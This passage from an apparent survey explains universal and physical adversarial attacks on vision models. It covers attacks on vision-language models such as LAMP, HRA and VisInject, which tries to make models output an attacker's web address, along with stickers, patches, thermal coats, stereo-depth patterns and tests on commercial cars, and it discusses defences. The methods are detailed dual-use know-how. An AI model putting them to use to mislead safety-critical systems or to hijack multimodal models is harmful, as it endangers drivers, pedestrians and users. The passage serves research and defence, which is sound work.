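An attacker can also train a second network, called a generator, to produce v. The attacker uses the gradient of the average loss to update the generator's parameters instead of updating v directly. If the generator takes random numbers as input, it can produce many different perturbations without being retrained.

Other methods need few images or none. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes one that needs only a small number of images. It examines how a network's internal features respond to small input changes and picks the direction with the strongest response. Data-free methods use only the network. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes one that looks for a perturbation that maximises the average activation in several layers, so that it overwhelms the activations a real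 image would produce. Another first synthesises images that the network strongly assigns to each label, then trains a generator on them.

Zhang and colleagues collected fooling rates for these methods at a budget of 10/255:

| Method | Images used | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | ImageNet | 78.9% | 78.3% | 84.0% |
| Generator (GAP) | ImageNet | 82.7% | 83.7% | – |
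| Averaged gradient | ImageNet | 88.9% | 94.3% | 90.1% |
| Large activations (FFF) | None | 56.4% | 47.1% | – |
| Large activations, improved (GD-UAP) | None | 71.4% | 63.1% | 37.3% |
| Synthetic images (AAA) | None | 75.3% | 71.6% | 60.7% |
| Averaged gradient, targeted | Unrelated photographs | 76.8% | 92.2% | 79.9% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because Zhang and colleagues describe their own figures as the share of misclassified images, which may include images the network misclassified even without the attack. The larger differences show that an attacker who lacks the original training data can use other photographs with almost as much success, but is often much less successful without any photographs.

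Data-free perturbations can also be used defensively. *LymphNode* (2026) uses one to lock a model against unauthorised use, because the owner knows exactly which model to disable and wants to do so with little effort.

An attacker may also want to fool a model only on certain classes. A perturbation that makes the model miss only stop signs would attract less attention than one that makes it fail on everything. To find such a perturbation, the attacker can raise the loss on images of the chosen class and add a penalty for changing the labels of other images. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found some ImageNet classes much harder to attack this way than others.

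### Word sequences

For text, the equivalent is a short sequence of words, often called a trigger, that misleads a classifier when the attacker puts it in front of almost any text. The budget is the number of words. Words aren't continuous, so the attacker can't simply follow the gradient, but can use it to choose replacements:

1. Start with a few neutral words and add them to a batch of texts.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the embedding of each added word.
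3. For each position, score every word in the vocabulary by

$$(e_{w'}-e_w)\cdot\bar g$$

4. Test the highest-scoring replacements on the batch, keep the best and repeat.

Here e_w is the embedding of the current word, e_w′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, and ḡ is the average gradient. The score estimates how much the swap would raise the loss. The estimate may be inaccurate because the two embeddings may be far apart, so the attacker has to test the candidates.

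A trigger made of unrelated words looks odd to anyone who reads the text. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists work on triggers that read more like natural language, and on universal attacks against speech and speaker recognition. A fixed sound is particularly useful against live speech because the attacker doesn't know in advance what someone will say.

### Across inputs and across models

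A universal perturbation works on many inputs, but one that fools a network on 90% of images may still rarely fool another network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they often worked on other networks too. The perturbation made for VGG-19 fooled every other network on more than 53% of images, while the one made for GoogLeNet fooled the others on at most 46.2%.

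Those attacks were untargeted. Targeted universal perturbations transfer much worse. Zhang and colleagues made one on VGG-16 that caused the network to label 82.9% of images as sea lions. The same perturbation produced that label for 13.7% of images on the closely related VGG-19 and for at most 0.03% on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, although it still changed the labels of 37% to 54% of images on those three. Park and colleagues also found that targeted universal perturbations transferred less well than targeted per-image ones, even among images that had fooled the original network. This fits their finding that universal perturbations contain fewer of the features that separately trained networks share.

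An attacker who wants one perturbation to work across models as well as inputs can average the loss over several models and many inputs. Fernandez and colleagues made roadside pictures for each of their three driving models separately, and also optimised one picture on all three together.

### Several images in one question

When a model answers questions about pictures, a universal perturbation can also be made to work across different wordings of the question and different images alongside the altered one. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who posts pictures on a web page and can't control which other pictures a model will read with them, or in what order.

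They trained two perturbations, with a budget of 12/255, using 17,000 examples and one open model, Mantis-CLIP. The loss lowers the probability of the correct answer and pushes the model's internal states and attention weights away from their usual values. Attention weights determine how much each part of the input draws on every other part. A "contagious" term makes the clean images and the text draw more on the altered images, so the damage spreads. Another term weakens the link between an image and its number in the prompt, such as "image 2", so the attack depends less on the image's position.

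Across seven models and five sets of questions, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attack in each setting. Using two perturbations instead of one helped a lot, but adding more helped little. The benefit of the contagious term is less clear. Removing it lowered success on one test from 73.4% to 70.3% in one experiment and to 61.1% in another.

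LAMP's absolute success rates are hard to interpret. It succeeded 71.9% of the time on Mantis-CLIP, the model it was trained on, but 79.9% of the time on Qwen-VL-Chat, which was not used in training. Attacks rarely work better on a new model. One possible reason is that the paper counts incorrect answers as successes, and Qwen-VL-Chat may get more of these questions wrong even without an attack. LAMP's 19.5-point lead over earlier attacks is better evidence of its effectiveness, since all the attacks were tested on the same questions.

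### An image pattern and a word together

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) presents HRA, an attack on models that match pictures with captions. HRA combines a universal image perturbation with a universal word.

For the image part, HRA averages gradients over batches and adds momentum from past steps. It also includes gradients computed a few steps ahead, to avoid exploiting a weakness that only the surrogate has. For the text part, it masks each word in the training captions, measures how much the caption's embedding changes and keeps the most influential words. It then inserts these into other captions and selects the one that disrupts them most. At test time, the attacker replaces one word in each caption with the selected word.

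The table gives results for perturbations made on a CLIP model, with an image budget of 12/255. An attack succeeds if the model no longer ranks the correct match first.

| Target | Search | Both parts | Image part only | Word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | Caption for an image | 76.6% | 67.4% | 40.5% |
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | Image for a caption | 88.5% | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| ALBEF | Caption for an image | 41.0% | 20.3% | 22.7% |
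| ALBEF | Image for a caption | 70.3% | 21.2% | 58.0% |
| TCL | Caption for an image | 52.4% | 24.3% | 35.3% |
| TCL | Image for a caption | 77.0% | 24.4% | 69.1% |

On ALBEF and TCL, which differ more from the surrogate, the single word does more damage than the image perturbation. But this version of HRA replaces the most important word in each caption. If "dog" disappears from "a dog on a beach", the correct photograph may no longer be the best match, so some of these failures are reasonable matches for the changed caption. Finding the most important word also takes a separate computation for every caption, which loses part of the advantage of a universal attack. When the attacker replaces a random word instead, the attack's success rate on ALBEF falls from 41.0% to 32.2% for captions and from 70.3% to 57.7% for images.

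The image perturbation has a smaller effect on other tasks. When the researchers used the perturbation on the captioning model BLIP, its CIDEr score, which compares generated captions with captions written by people, fell from 131.4 to 106.6. The captions were worse but still useful.

### Disrupting an answer or choosing it

An attacker may want a model to output specific text, such as the address of a malicious website. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) argue that many reported success rates don't distinguish between changing an answer and inserting the attacker's content.

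They chose seven target phrases, including "visit www.example.com". For each phrase and each of three sets of surrogate models, they optimised one image to make the models produce the phrase, drawing a question at random from a pool of 60 at each step. The resulting image looked nothing like a photograph, so they used AnyAttack, an existing attack network, to turn it into noise of at most 16/255 that they could add to any picture. They added each of the 21 noise patterns to seven pictures and asked 15 questions about each, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers with and without the attack. They compared the text of each pair to measure whether the answer had changed, and used a language model to judge how much the meaning had changed and whether anything related to the target phrase had appeared.

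| Model | Wording changed | Meaning changed substantially | Any target-related content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.91% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.95% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

The attack changed the wording of 66.4% of answers, but only 50 answers (0.76%) contained anything related to the target, and two of those contained the target phrase itself. Liu and Lao describe this as a roughly 90-fold gap. The gap is about 62-fold if only substantial changes in meaning are counted, which occurred in 46.6% of answers. The 66.4% average is not typical of any model, because BLIP-2, which accounts for a third of the pairs, never changed its answer, while the others almost always did.

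Both exact insertions put the web address into a description of a screenshot of computer code, where an address could plausibly appear. More often, the model produced something of the same general kind as the target. For example, when the phrase was a request for a card number, a model said that a bill contained an account number and a bank name.

These results show that disruption is a poor measure of control, but they don't set a limit on what universal attacks can insert. Liu and Lao suspect that AnyAttack's network loses much of the target phrase when it makes the noise, because it wasn't trained to preserve exact wording. That loss may also explain why BLIP-2 was unaffected even though it was a surrogate. BLIP-2 also shrinks the image and compresses it into 32 tokens, which could remove the noise, and the experiments don't separate these causes. The table doesn't measure transfer, because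 every model in it was a surrogate for the patterns tested on it. In a single test on GPT-4o, the strongest example failed.

### What universality costs the attacker

With a universal perturbation, the attacker doesn't have to compute a new perturbation for each input. HRA's image perturbation took about nine minutes to train on one GPU, and attacking each new image then only requires adding the perturbation to it. The attacker also doesn't have to see the input beforehand, so the same perturbation can be added to live video.

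A universal perturbation has to be larger than one made for a single image. The figures from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues imply that the smallest per-image perturbation has an L2 length of about 50, or an eighth of a brightness step per value. Their universal budget of 2,000 is 40 times that. They called the result "quasi-imperceptible", and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that people can often just make out a distortion of this size. Better methods have since reduced the size needed. In November 2026, *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* reported that, on the task of following objects through a video, its perturbation at 4/255 did about as much damage as the previous best method did at 10/255.

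A fixed pattern is also easier to discover. A defender who collects many altered images can average them, which blurs the photographs together but leaves the pattern. If pixel values vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 60 brightness steps, the average of 400 images has a standard deviation of about 3. Once the defender subtracts the average of ordinary photographs, a pattern of 10 steps stands out. The defender can then look for the pattern in new images or subtract it from them.

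If a network is trained on universal perturbations, an attacker can compute a new one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images altered with ten universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. Repeating the procedure raised it to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%. Training on a few perturbations therefore gives limited protection, because changes in other directions can still fool the network on many inputs.

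Adversarial training does better because it computes new perturbations as the network changes. Shared adversarial training computes each perturbation for a group of images instead of a single image, to defend specifically against universal attacks. The 2018 paper that proposed it found that the defended networks stopped giving nearly all altered images the same label. The study of class-wise perturbations found that perturbations computed for individual images on adversarially trained networks have no common direction, so an attacker has much less to exploit with a universal perturbation.

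## How physical attacks survive printing, distance and light

A physical attacker has to turn the perturbation into an object, which a camera then turns back into numbers. Each step alters the perturbation, whereas a digital attack delivers it to the model exactly as computed.

### From the design file to the model's input

| Step | What happens | What the perturbation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Printer | Replaces colours it can't produce and prints others inaccurately | Small differences in colour |
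| Object | Bends, tilts and moves in front of a background that the attacker doesn't control | Exact alignment, and any changes outside the object |
| Air and light | Sunlight, shadow and haze alter brightness, colour and contrast | Exact colour values |
| Lens | Shrinks and blurs distant objects | Fine detail |
| Sensor | Records one noisy value per pixel and colour | Detail smaller than a pixel, and changes fainter than the noise |
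| Image processing | Crops, resizes and compresses the picture | Exact pixel positions and more fine detail |

Printing alone can introduce errors large enough to hide a faint perturbation. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a face-recognition network by changing photographs of faces by an average of 1.7 per pixel. When they printed and scanned perturbations, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, over 13 times as much.

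Distance removes detail. A surface facing the camera covers

$$\text{pixels}=\frac{F\times\text{size}}{\text{distance}}$$

where F is the camera's focal length in pixels. If F is 1,000, a stop sign 75 cm wide spans 75 pixels at 10 metres and 25 pixels at 30 metres. A 10 cm sticker on it spans 10 pixels at the nearer distance and about three at the farther one. Turning the sign 60 degrees away from the camera roughly halves these widths.

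Suppose an attacker prints a perturbation of 224 by 224 pixels over the whole sign. At 30 metres, each camera pixel averages about 80 printed pixels. If the perturbation brightens or darkens each printed pixel independently by 8 brightness steps out of 255, most of the changes cancel, and the average typically shifts by 8/√80, or 0.9 of a step. A black sticker 10 cm wide covers about 30 by 30 printed pixels and darkens all of them, so the camera still records a dark spot.

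For this reason, physical attacks usually make large changes over connected areas. These changes also tend to be local, because an attacker can put a sticker on a sign but can't change the street behind it.

### Photographed prints

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested how much of an ordinary digital attack's effect survives printing and photographing. They printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, indoors and from roughly straight ahead. Codes in the corners of each sheet let software crop and straighten the pictures before Inception-v3 classified them.

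The attack used FGSM to change each pixel value by at most 16/255, without accounting for how the camera would alter the image. The network correctly labelled 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images, compared with 79.8% of the photographed clean ones.

The table shows how often the network correctly labelled printed and photographed copies of images that had fooled it as files. Kurakin and colleagues call this the destruction rate. The iterative attacks are much like PGD.

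| Budget | FGSM | Iterative, any wrong label | Iterative, least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8/255 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4/255 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2/255 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

The attacks that fooled the network more often as digital files fooled it less often as photographs. At 16/255, the attack that aimed for the least likely label cut accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues think this is because iterative attacks depend on subtle combinations of exact pixel values. These attacks survived even less often when the experiment included only adversarial images whose files the network had confidently misclassified. For the iterative attack that accepted any wrong label, the destruction rate at 16/255 rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. Each experiment used only 102 images, so small differences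 in the table mean little.

In separate tests on image files, changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM examples and fewer than 5% of the iterative examples designed to cause any wrong label rather than a specific one. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% of the iterative examples.

Faint noise can survive printing if the attacker accounts for the printer. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations of 2/255 to 16/255 failed after printing. The paper's method computes the loss from the model's predictions on the printed and photographed image, and approximates the gradient through those steps. In many cases this reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero, although the same perturbations did poorly as digital files. The experiment followed Kurakin's set-up, so it doesn't show that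 such noise would work on a road sign 30 metres away.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

Kurakin's prints had to work from only one direction. According to *Adversarial camera stickers*, Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that physical attacks were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with expectation over transformation (EOT), which puts the changes of view into the optimisation:

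$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x+\delta)\big)-\lambda\,d\big(t(x+\delta),\,t(x)\big)\Big]$$

For a solid object, x is its surface texture, and t turns the texture into a picture of the object under one viewing condition, drawn from a set of conditions T. The first term is the log-probability of the attacker's label y\*. The second penalises visible change, with d measuring the colour difference between the altered and original objects as the camera would see them. The attack works as follows:

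1. Sample a viewing condition, such as a camera position, background, brightness and amount of noise.
2. Render the altered object under that condition.
3. Run the model on the picture and compute the gradient with respect to the texture.
4. Do the same for other conditions and average the gradients.
5. Update the texture, keep its colours within the valid range, and start again with new conditions.

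Step 3 requires a gradient through the renderer. For a fixed pose, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so t(x) = Rx + b for some matrix R. If g is the gradient with respect to the picture, the gradient with respect to the texture is Rᵀg. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views per update. Because computing new poses is slow, they reused up to 80% of the views in the next update.

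"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a turtle and a baseball made on a colour 3D printer. Because the printer's colours varied from one print to the next, the paper treated the colour error as another random condition and multiplied each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. It also varied overall brightness by a factor of 0.5 to 2 and let the object face any direction.

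Inception-v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, gave it another wrong label in 16% and recognised a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59% of photographs and "baseball" in 10%. Many of the other errors were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. In simulation, the attack succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across 200 combinations of object and target, but the rate varied widely between combinations, so two printed objects are a small sample.

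With EOT, the attacker chooses how much variation to cover. A wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation, and too wide a range makes the attack impossible. For example, no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. EOT gives no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen range.

The turtle's texture works from many angles but only on that turtle. Universal perturbations work on many inputs, but Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary tests that they don't automatically withstand changes of view.

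### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Sharif and colleagues designed eyeglass frames to make a face-recognition network misidentify the wearer. They added two terms to the loss, one to account for the printer and one for the camera.

The non-printability score is high for colours that the printer can't produce:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)=\sum_{c\in\delta}\ \prod_{p\in P}\lvert c-p\rvert$$

The sum covers the colours c in the pattern, and P is a set of printable colours. If c matches any colour in P, one factor is zero, so the product is zero. To find P, the researchers printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the recorded colours to 30 representative ones. They also measured how the printer distorted each colour, so that they could send it a different colour that would print as the one they wanted.

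The second term, total variation, is high when neighbouring pixels differ:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i+1,j})^2+(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

In a square of 10 by 10 pixels, half black (0) and half white (1), the total variation is 10 if the black pixels fill the left half and about 133 if black and white alternate like a chessboard. From a distance, the chessboard blurs into grey, while the two halves remain distinct. Minimising total variation therefore favours patterns that a camera can record. Sharif and colleagues also wanted smooth patterns because they look more natural.

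The full problem for an attacker who wants to pass as person y\* is

$$\min_\delta\ \sum_{x\in X} L\big(f(x+\delta),y^*\big)+\kappa_1\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)+\kappa_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)$$

where X is a set of photographs of the attacker and the constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of each term. The set X covers small changes in pose and expression. The researchers also moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees during the optimisation, since glasses shift when people wear them.

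Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, which cost about $0.22 a pair, in a room without exterior windows and at a fixed distance from the camera. They tested two networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. The frames prevented correct recognition in 80% to 100% of photographs. Impersonation was less reliable. Four of the six attempts to pass as a particular person succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs, and the other two in about 16%. When the network had to reach a minimum confidence before accepting a match, those two attempts failed completely.

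One wearer could not evade the ten-person network with the normal frames. He was the only researcher in its training photographs who wore glasses, so the network may have associated glasses with him. Larger frames, which covered 10% of the image instead of about 6%, raised his success rate to 80%.

*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) reports eyeglass frames that are more robust and less conspicuous. According to *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to defeat face recognition, researchers tried larger patches and stickers because eyeglass frames cover only a small area, and attacks printed on face masks became possible once COVID-19 made masks normal. Some researchers now simulate the whole face in three dimensions, including its shape and lighting.

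### Stickers on a real sign

Eykholt and colleagues combined these ideas for the stop sign:

$$\min_\delta\ \lambda\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[L\big(f(x_i+A_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign, and Aᵢ shifts, scales and tilts the stickers to match that picture. To place the mask, the researchers first optimised a perturbation over the whole sign with an L1 penalty. This penalty adds up the sizes of all the changes, which favours changes in a few places. They then put the stickers where the changes were concentrated and optimised again.

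The stop-sign researchers used real photographs of the sign as well as simulated changes, unlike Athalye's group, arguing that a simulation may miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that photographing every object is expensive and that the method doesn't extend to solid objects seen from all sides. Comparing success rates can't settle the dispute, because the stop-sign classifier had 17 labels and the turtle classifier had 1,000.

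The sign fooled the classifier in every stationary test, but sometimes only narrowly. From 15 feet straight ahead, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" 79% confidence and "stop" 5%. From 5 feet at a 45-degree angle, it gave them 37% and 31%. On a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, similar stickers produced the chosen label from 80% of positions and in 87.5% of frames filmed from a moving car.

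### A patch for any scene

The stop-sign stickers and the eyeglass frames were each made for one object or face. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a printed patch that an attacker can place beside any object. They optimised

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,l,t}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]$$

where A rotates and scales the patch p according to t and pastes it into the image x at position l.

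The patch is visible because its pixels may differ by any amount from those they cover. It is universal because the average covers many images x, and it can work physically because the average also covers positions, sizes and rotations. Like other universal perturbations, the patch needs strong features of its own, which are also more likely to survive printing.

In a demonstration, the network VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests on hundreds of ImageNet photographs, the patch worked much better than a picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues think this is because a classifier has to give the whole image one label and so learns to pick out the most prominent object. They expected a detector, which labels objects separately, to find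 a toaster where the patch was and still recognise everything else.

Printing can weaken even a conspicuous patch. Brown and colleagues' patch fooled a phone app only when it filled much of the picture, and they suggest this may be because they didn't optimise it for printable colours. They also recommend keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright.

The five founding experiments all used full access to the model, but they tested very different conditions.

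| Experiment | Object | Setting | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | Printed photographs | Indoors, phone roughly straight ahead | Any wrong label | 63.6% wrong with FGSM at 16/255, against 20.2% for clean prints |
| Sharif and colleagues | Eyeglass frames | Windowless room, fixed distance | Avoid recognition | 80–100% |
| Sharif and colleagues | Eyeglass frames | The same | Pass as a chosen person | 16–100% |
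| Athalye and colleagues | 3D-printed turtle and baseball | 100 photographs each, varied viewpoints | A chosen label | 82% and 59% |
| Brown and colleagues | Printed patch | Tabletop with other objects | A chosen label | Demonstration only |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Stickers on a stop sign | 15 fixed positions | A chosen label | 100% |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Stickers on a stop sign | Car moving at up to 20 miles per hour | A chosen label | 84.8% of frames |

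### Light instead of stickers

An attacker can also change what a camera records by adding light. Projected light leaves nothing on the object, and the attacker can switch it off. But a projector can only brighten a surface, so the set S of allowed perturbations contains no darkening. The effect also depends on the ambient light. A projector that spreads 3,000 lumens over one square metre adds 3,000 lux, which is about 3% of direct sunlight (around 100,000 lux) but far more than street lighting at night.

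An attacker can use light that people can't see instead of a disguise. In *Invisible Mask* (2018), the attacker wears a small device that emits infrared light, which many cameras record. In over 70% of tests on a large dataset, the method found an adversarial example that infrared light could produce. This rate doesn't measure how often a person wearing the device would succeed.

Other attacks exploit the lens. *DoubleStar* (2022) uses lens flare, the stray light that appears in a picture when a bright source shines into the camera, to disrupt obstacle avoidance in drones and vehicles. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) uses scratches on a transparent camera cover to spread bright lights already in the scene into streaks, which change a model's estimate of distance. When the researchers covered only one lens of a two-lens camera with a scratched cover, the camera detected a false surface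 much closer than the real one.

### Hiding from a thermal camera

A thermal camera records heat radiation instead of visible light, so printed colours are of little use. The attacker has to change how warm the surface appears. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (August 2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues did this by fixing 36 squares of aerogel, a lightweight insulating material, inside a coat. Each square is 6 cm wide. The squares block body heat and appear black to the camera, while the coat looks ordinary to people.

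Since every square is black, the attacker optimises only positions and angles, 36 × 3 = 108 numbers in total. Zhu and colleagues built three-dimensional models of a person and a coat and covered them with real thermal photographs, taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors. At each step they rendered the person from a random angle, pasted the picture into a street scene, and adjusted the squares to lower the detector's confidence that a person was present. Following EOT, they also varied the brightness and moved the squares by up to half a centimetre, because clothes shift and sewing is imprecise.

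Eight volunteers wore the coats 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera and turned around while it filmed. The table shows how often the detector YOLOv9 missed them.

| Coat | Simulation | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Squares at random positions | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Squares at optimised positions | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The control with random squares shows that insulation alone hides some people, but most of the effect comes from the arrangement. Adding more insulation didn't help in simulation, where 60 squares did slightly worse than 36. The success rates also depend on the detector's threshold, since a person counted as missed if the detector was less than 70% confident. With a lower threshold, the detector would catch more of the volunteers, though the optimised coat beat the random one at every threshold tested.

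Like the stickers, the coat has physical limits. It worked at least 78% of the time from 3 to 8 metres, but its success rate fell quickly beyond 8 metres because the squares became too small in the picture. Above about 30°C, the squares are almost as warm as the body, so the pattern fades. When people standing up crossed their arms, they covered part of the pattern, and the success rate fell from 81% to 61%.

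### Repeated stripes and stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from the shift between their pictures, called the disparity. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. If the lenses are a distance B apart and the focal length is F pixels, an object at distance Z has a disparity of

$$d=\frac{FB}{Z}$$

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a spacing of 0.3 metres between lenses as common in self-driving systems. With that spacing and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the left and right images.

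To find the disparity, the software takes a point in the left picture and looks for the best match along the same row of the right one. *DepthVanish* (Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains how a repeated pattern disrupts this search. If C(x, d) is the mismatch at disparity d, and the pattern repeats every s pixels, then

$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)$$

for any whole number n. Every stripe looks like the next, so several disparities fit almost equally well. Suppose an object 10 metres away carries vertical stripes that repeat every 5 cm, or 5 pixels in the picture. The correct disparity is 30 pixels, but 35 and 25 fit too, and they put the object at 8.6 or 12 metres.

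Moving closer doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If the stripes repeat every w metres on a surface facing the camera, the possible distances are

$$Z_n=Z\,\frac{B}{B+nw}$$

so a mismatch by one stripe always gives the same proportional error. With these stripes, the object appears 14% too close or 20% too far away at any distance at which the camera can distinguish the stripes. Stripes 10 cm apart would make the errors 25% and 50%.

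A University of Florida team led by Sara Rampazzi found that repeating patterns can cause distance errors in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the university's September 2026 announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*. When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, a self-driving system judged part of the car to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. Rampazzi pointed out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. The team's defence for conventional algorithms recognises repeated patterns and keeps the system from choosing a wrong match.

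But stripes don't always work. Xing and colleagues filled a small patch with a simple repeated pattern, and the model estimated its distance as 7.1 metres, close to the true 7. They concluded that repetition alone creates too little ambiguity in a small area, so they optimised the pattern's spacing and structure instead. The optimised patches also misled a commercial depth camera. The Florida team found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, so design and position seem to matter as well as repetition.

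A physical attack on stereo vision must also account for a pattern on an object appearing in both the left and right pictures, shifted by the disparity, whereas a digital attacker could alter each picture independently. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) therefore renders a textured vehicle for both cameras at once. The texture is meant to make the vehicle's estimated depth merge with the background, so that the driving system misses the obstacle.

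### Between digital and physical

An attacker can display an adversarial image on a screen held up to a camera. The screen avoids the printer's errors and can show a new image at any moment. The attacker edits a file, as in a digital attack, but doesn't control the exact pixel values that reach the model, because the camera adds blur and noise and the viewing angle changes. The attacker therefore still has to average over viewing conditions when computing the image.

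Kurakin and colleagues describe a related trick against face recognition, in which someone shows the camera a photograph of an authorised user. *Invisible Mask* notes that such attacks are hard to hide, because anyone nearby can see a screen in place of a face. An attacker who instead breaks into the system and replaces the camera's video feed skips the physical steps, so the attack is digital even if the picture shows a street.

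Researchers often design an attack for the physical world but test it digitally. Brown and colleagues measured their patch's success rates by pasting it into photographs, and Fernandez and colleagues tested their roadside pictures in a driving simulator. Such tests can miss real-world conditions that affect the attack. The thermal coat's success rate was 6 percentage points lower in real indoor footage than in simulation, and 10 points lower in real outdoor footage.

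## What happens when attacks meet deployed systems

Most evidence about adversarial examples comes from laboratory tests on a single model, such as the road-sign classifier that Eykholt and colleagues attacked. Researchers test commercial products less often. Evidence from attacks by people with something to gain is rarest, because the operator has to notice the attack and report it. Success in the laboratory doesn't guarantee success in the other two settings. A product contains more than the model, and a criminal may choose a method that needs no optimisation.

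Authors don't always distinguish between these kinds of evidence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases and set aside a category in which academics had attacked production systems without malice. In those cases, it was unclear who would want to carry out the attack.

### Thirty tests on four cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, which used altered speed-limit signs and required no access to the model. That paper and the few that followed each tested a single vehicle. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 and 2024 car models from best-selling brands in the United States. Under an agreement with the manufacturers,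 they named five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but did not reveal which four they tested.

They chose the three sticker attacks that had already hidden signs from models other than the one used to make them. One was RP2, the method behind the stop-sign stickers. They prepared each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and put the resulting stickers on stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour signs. Not every car recognised both signs, so they tested five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, that made 30 combinations. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons.

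The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign, both of them stop signs shown to the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The laboratory results didn't even predict which attack would do best:

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
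|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

An attack that works half the time will fail all three runs in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failures may come from attacks with a moderate success rate. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, including one they didn't test, and assumes that all of a brand's models behave alike.

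### When the car stores the sign

A car's camera records a sign in many frames as the car approaches. Tracking software links detections from one frame to the next and typically keeps an object in memory for up to about three seconds after losing it. Three of the four cars kept signs in memory for much longer. Wang and colleagues showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. These three cars still responded as if the sign were there. They had stored its type and position, and deleted this information only after passing that position.

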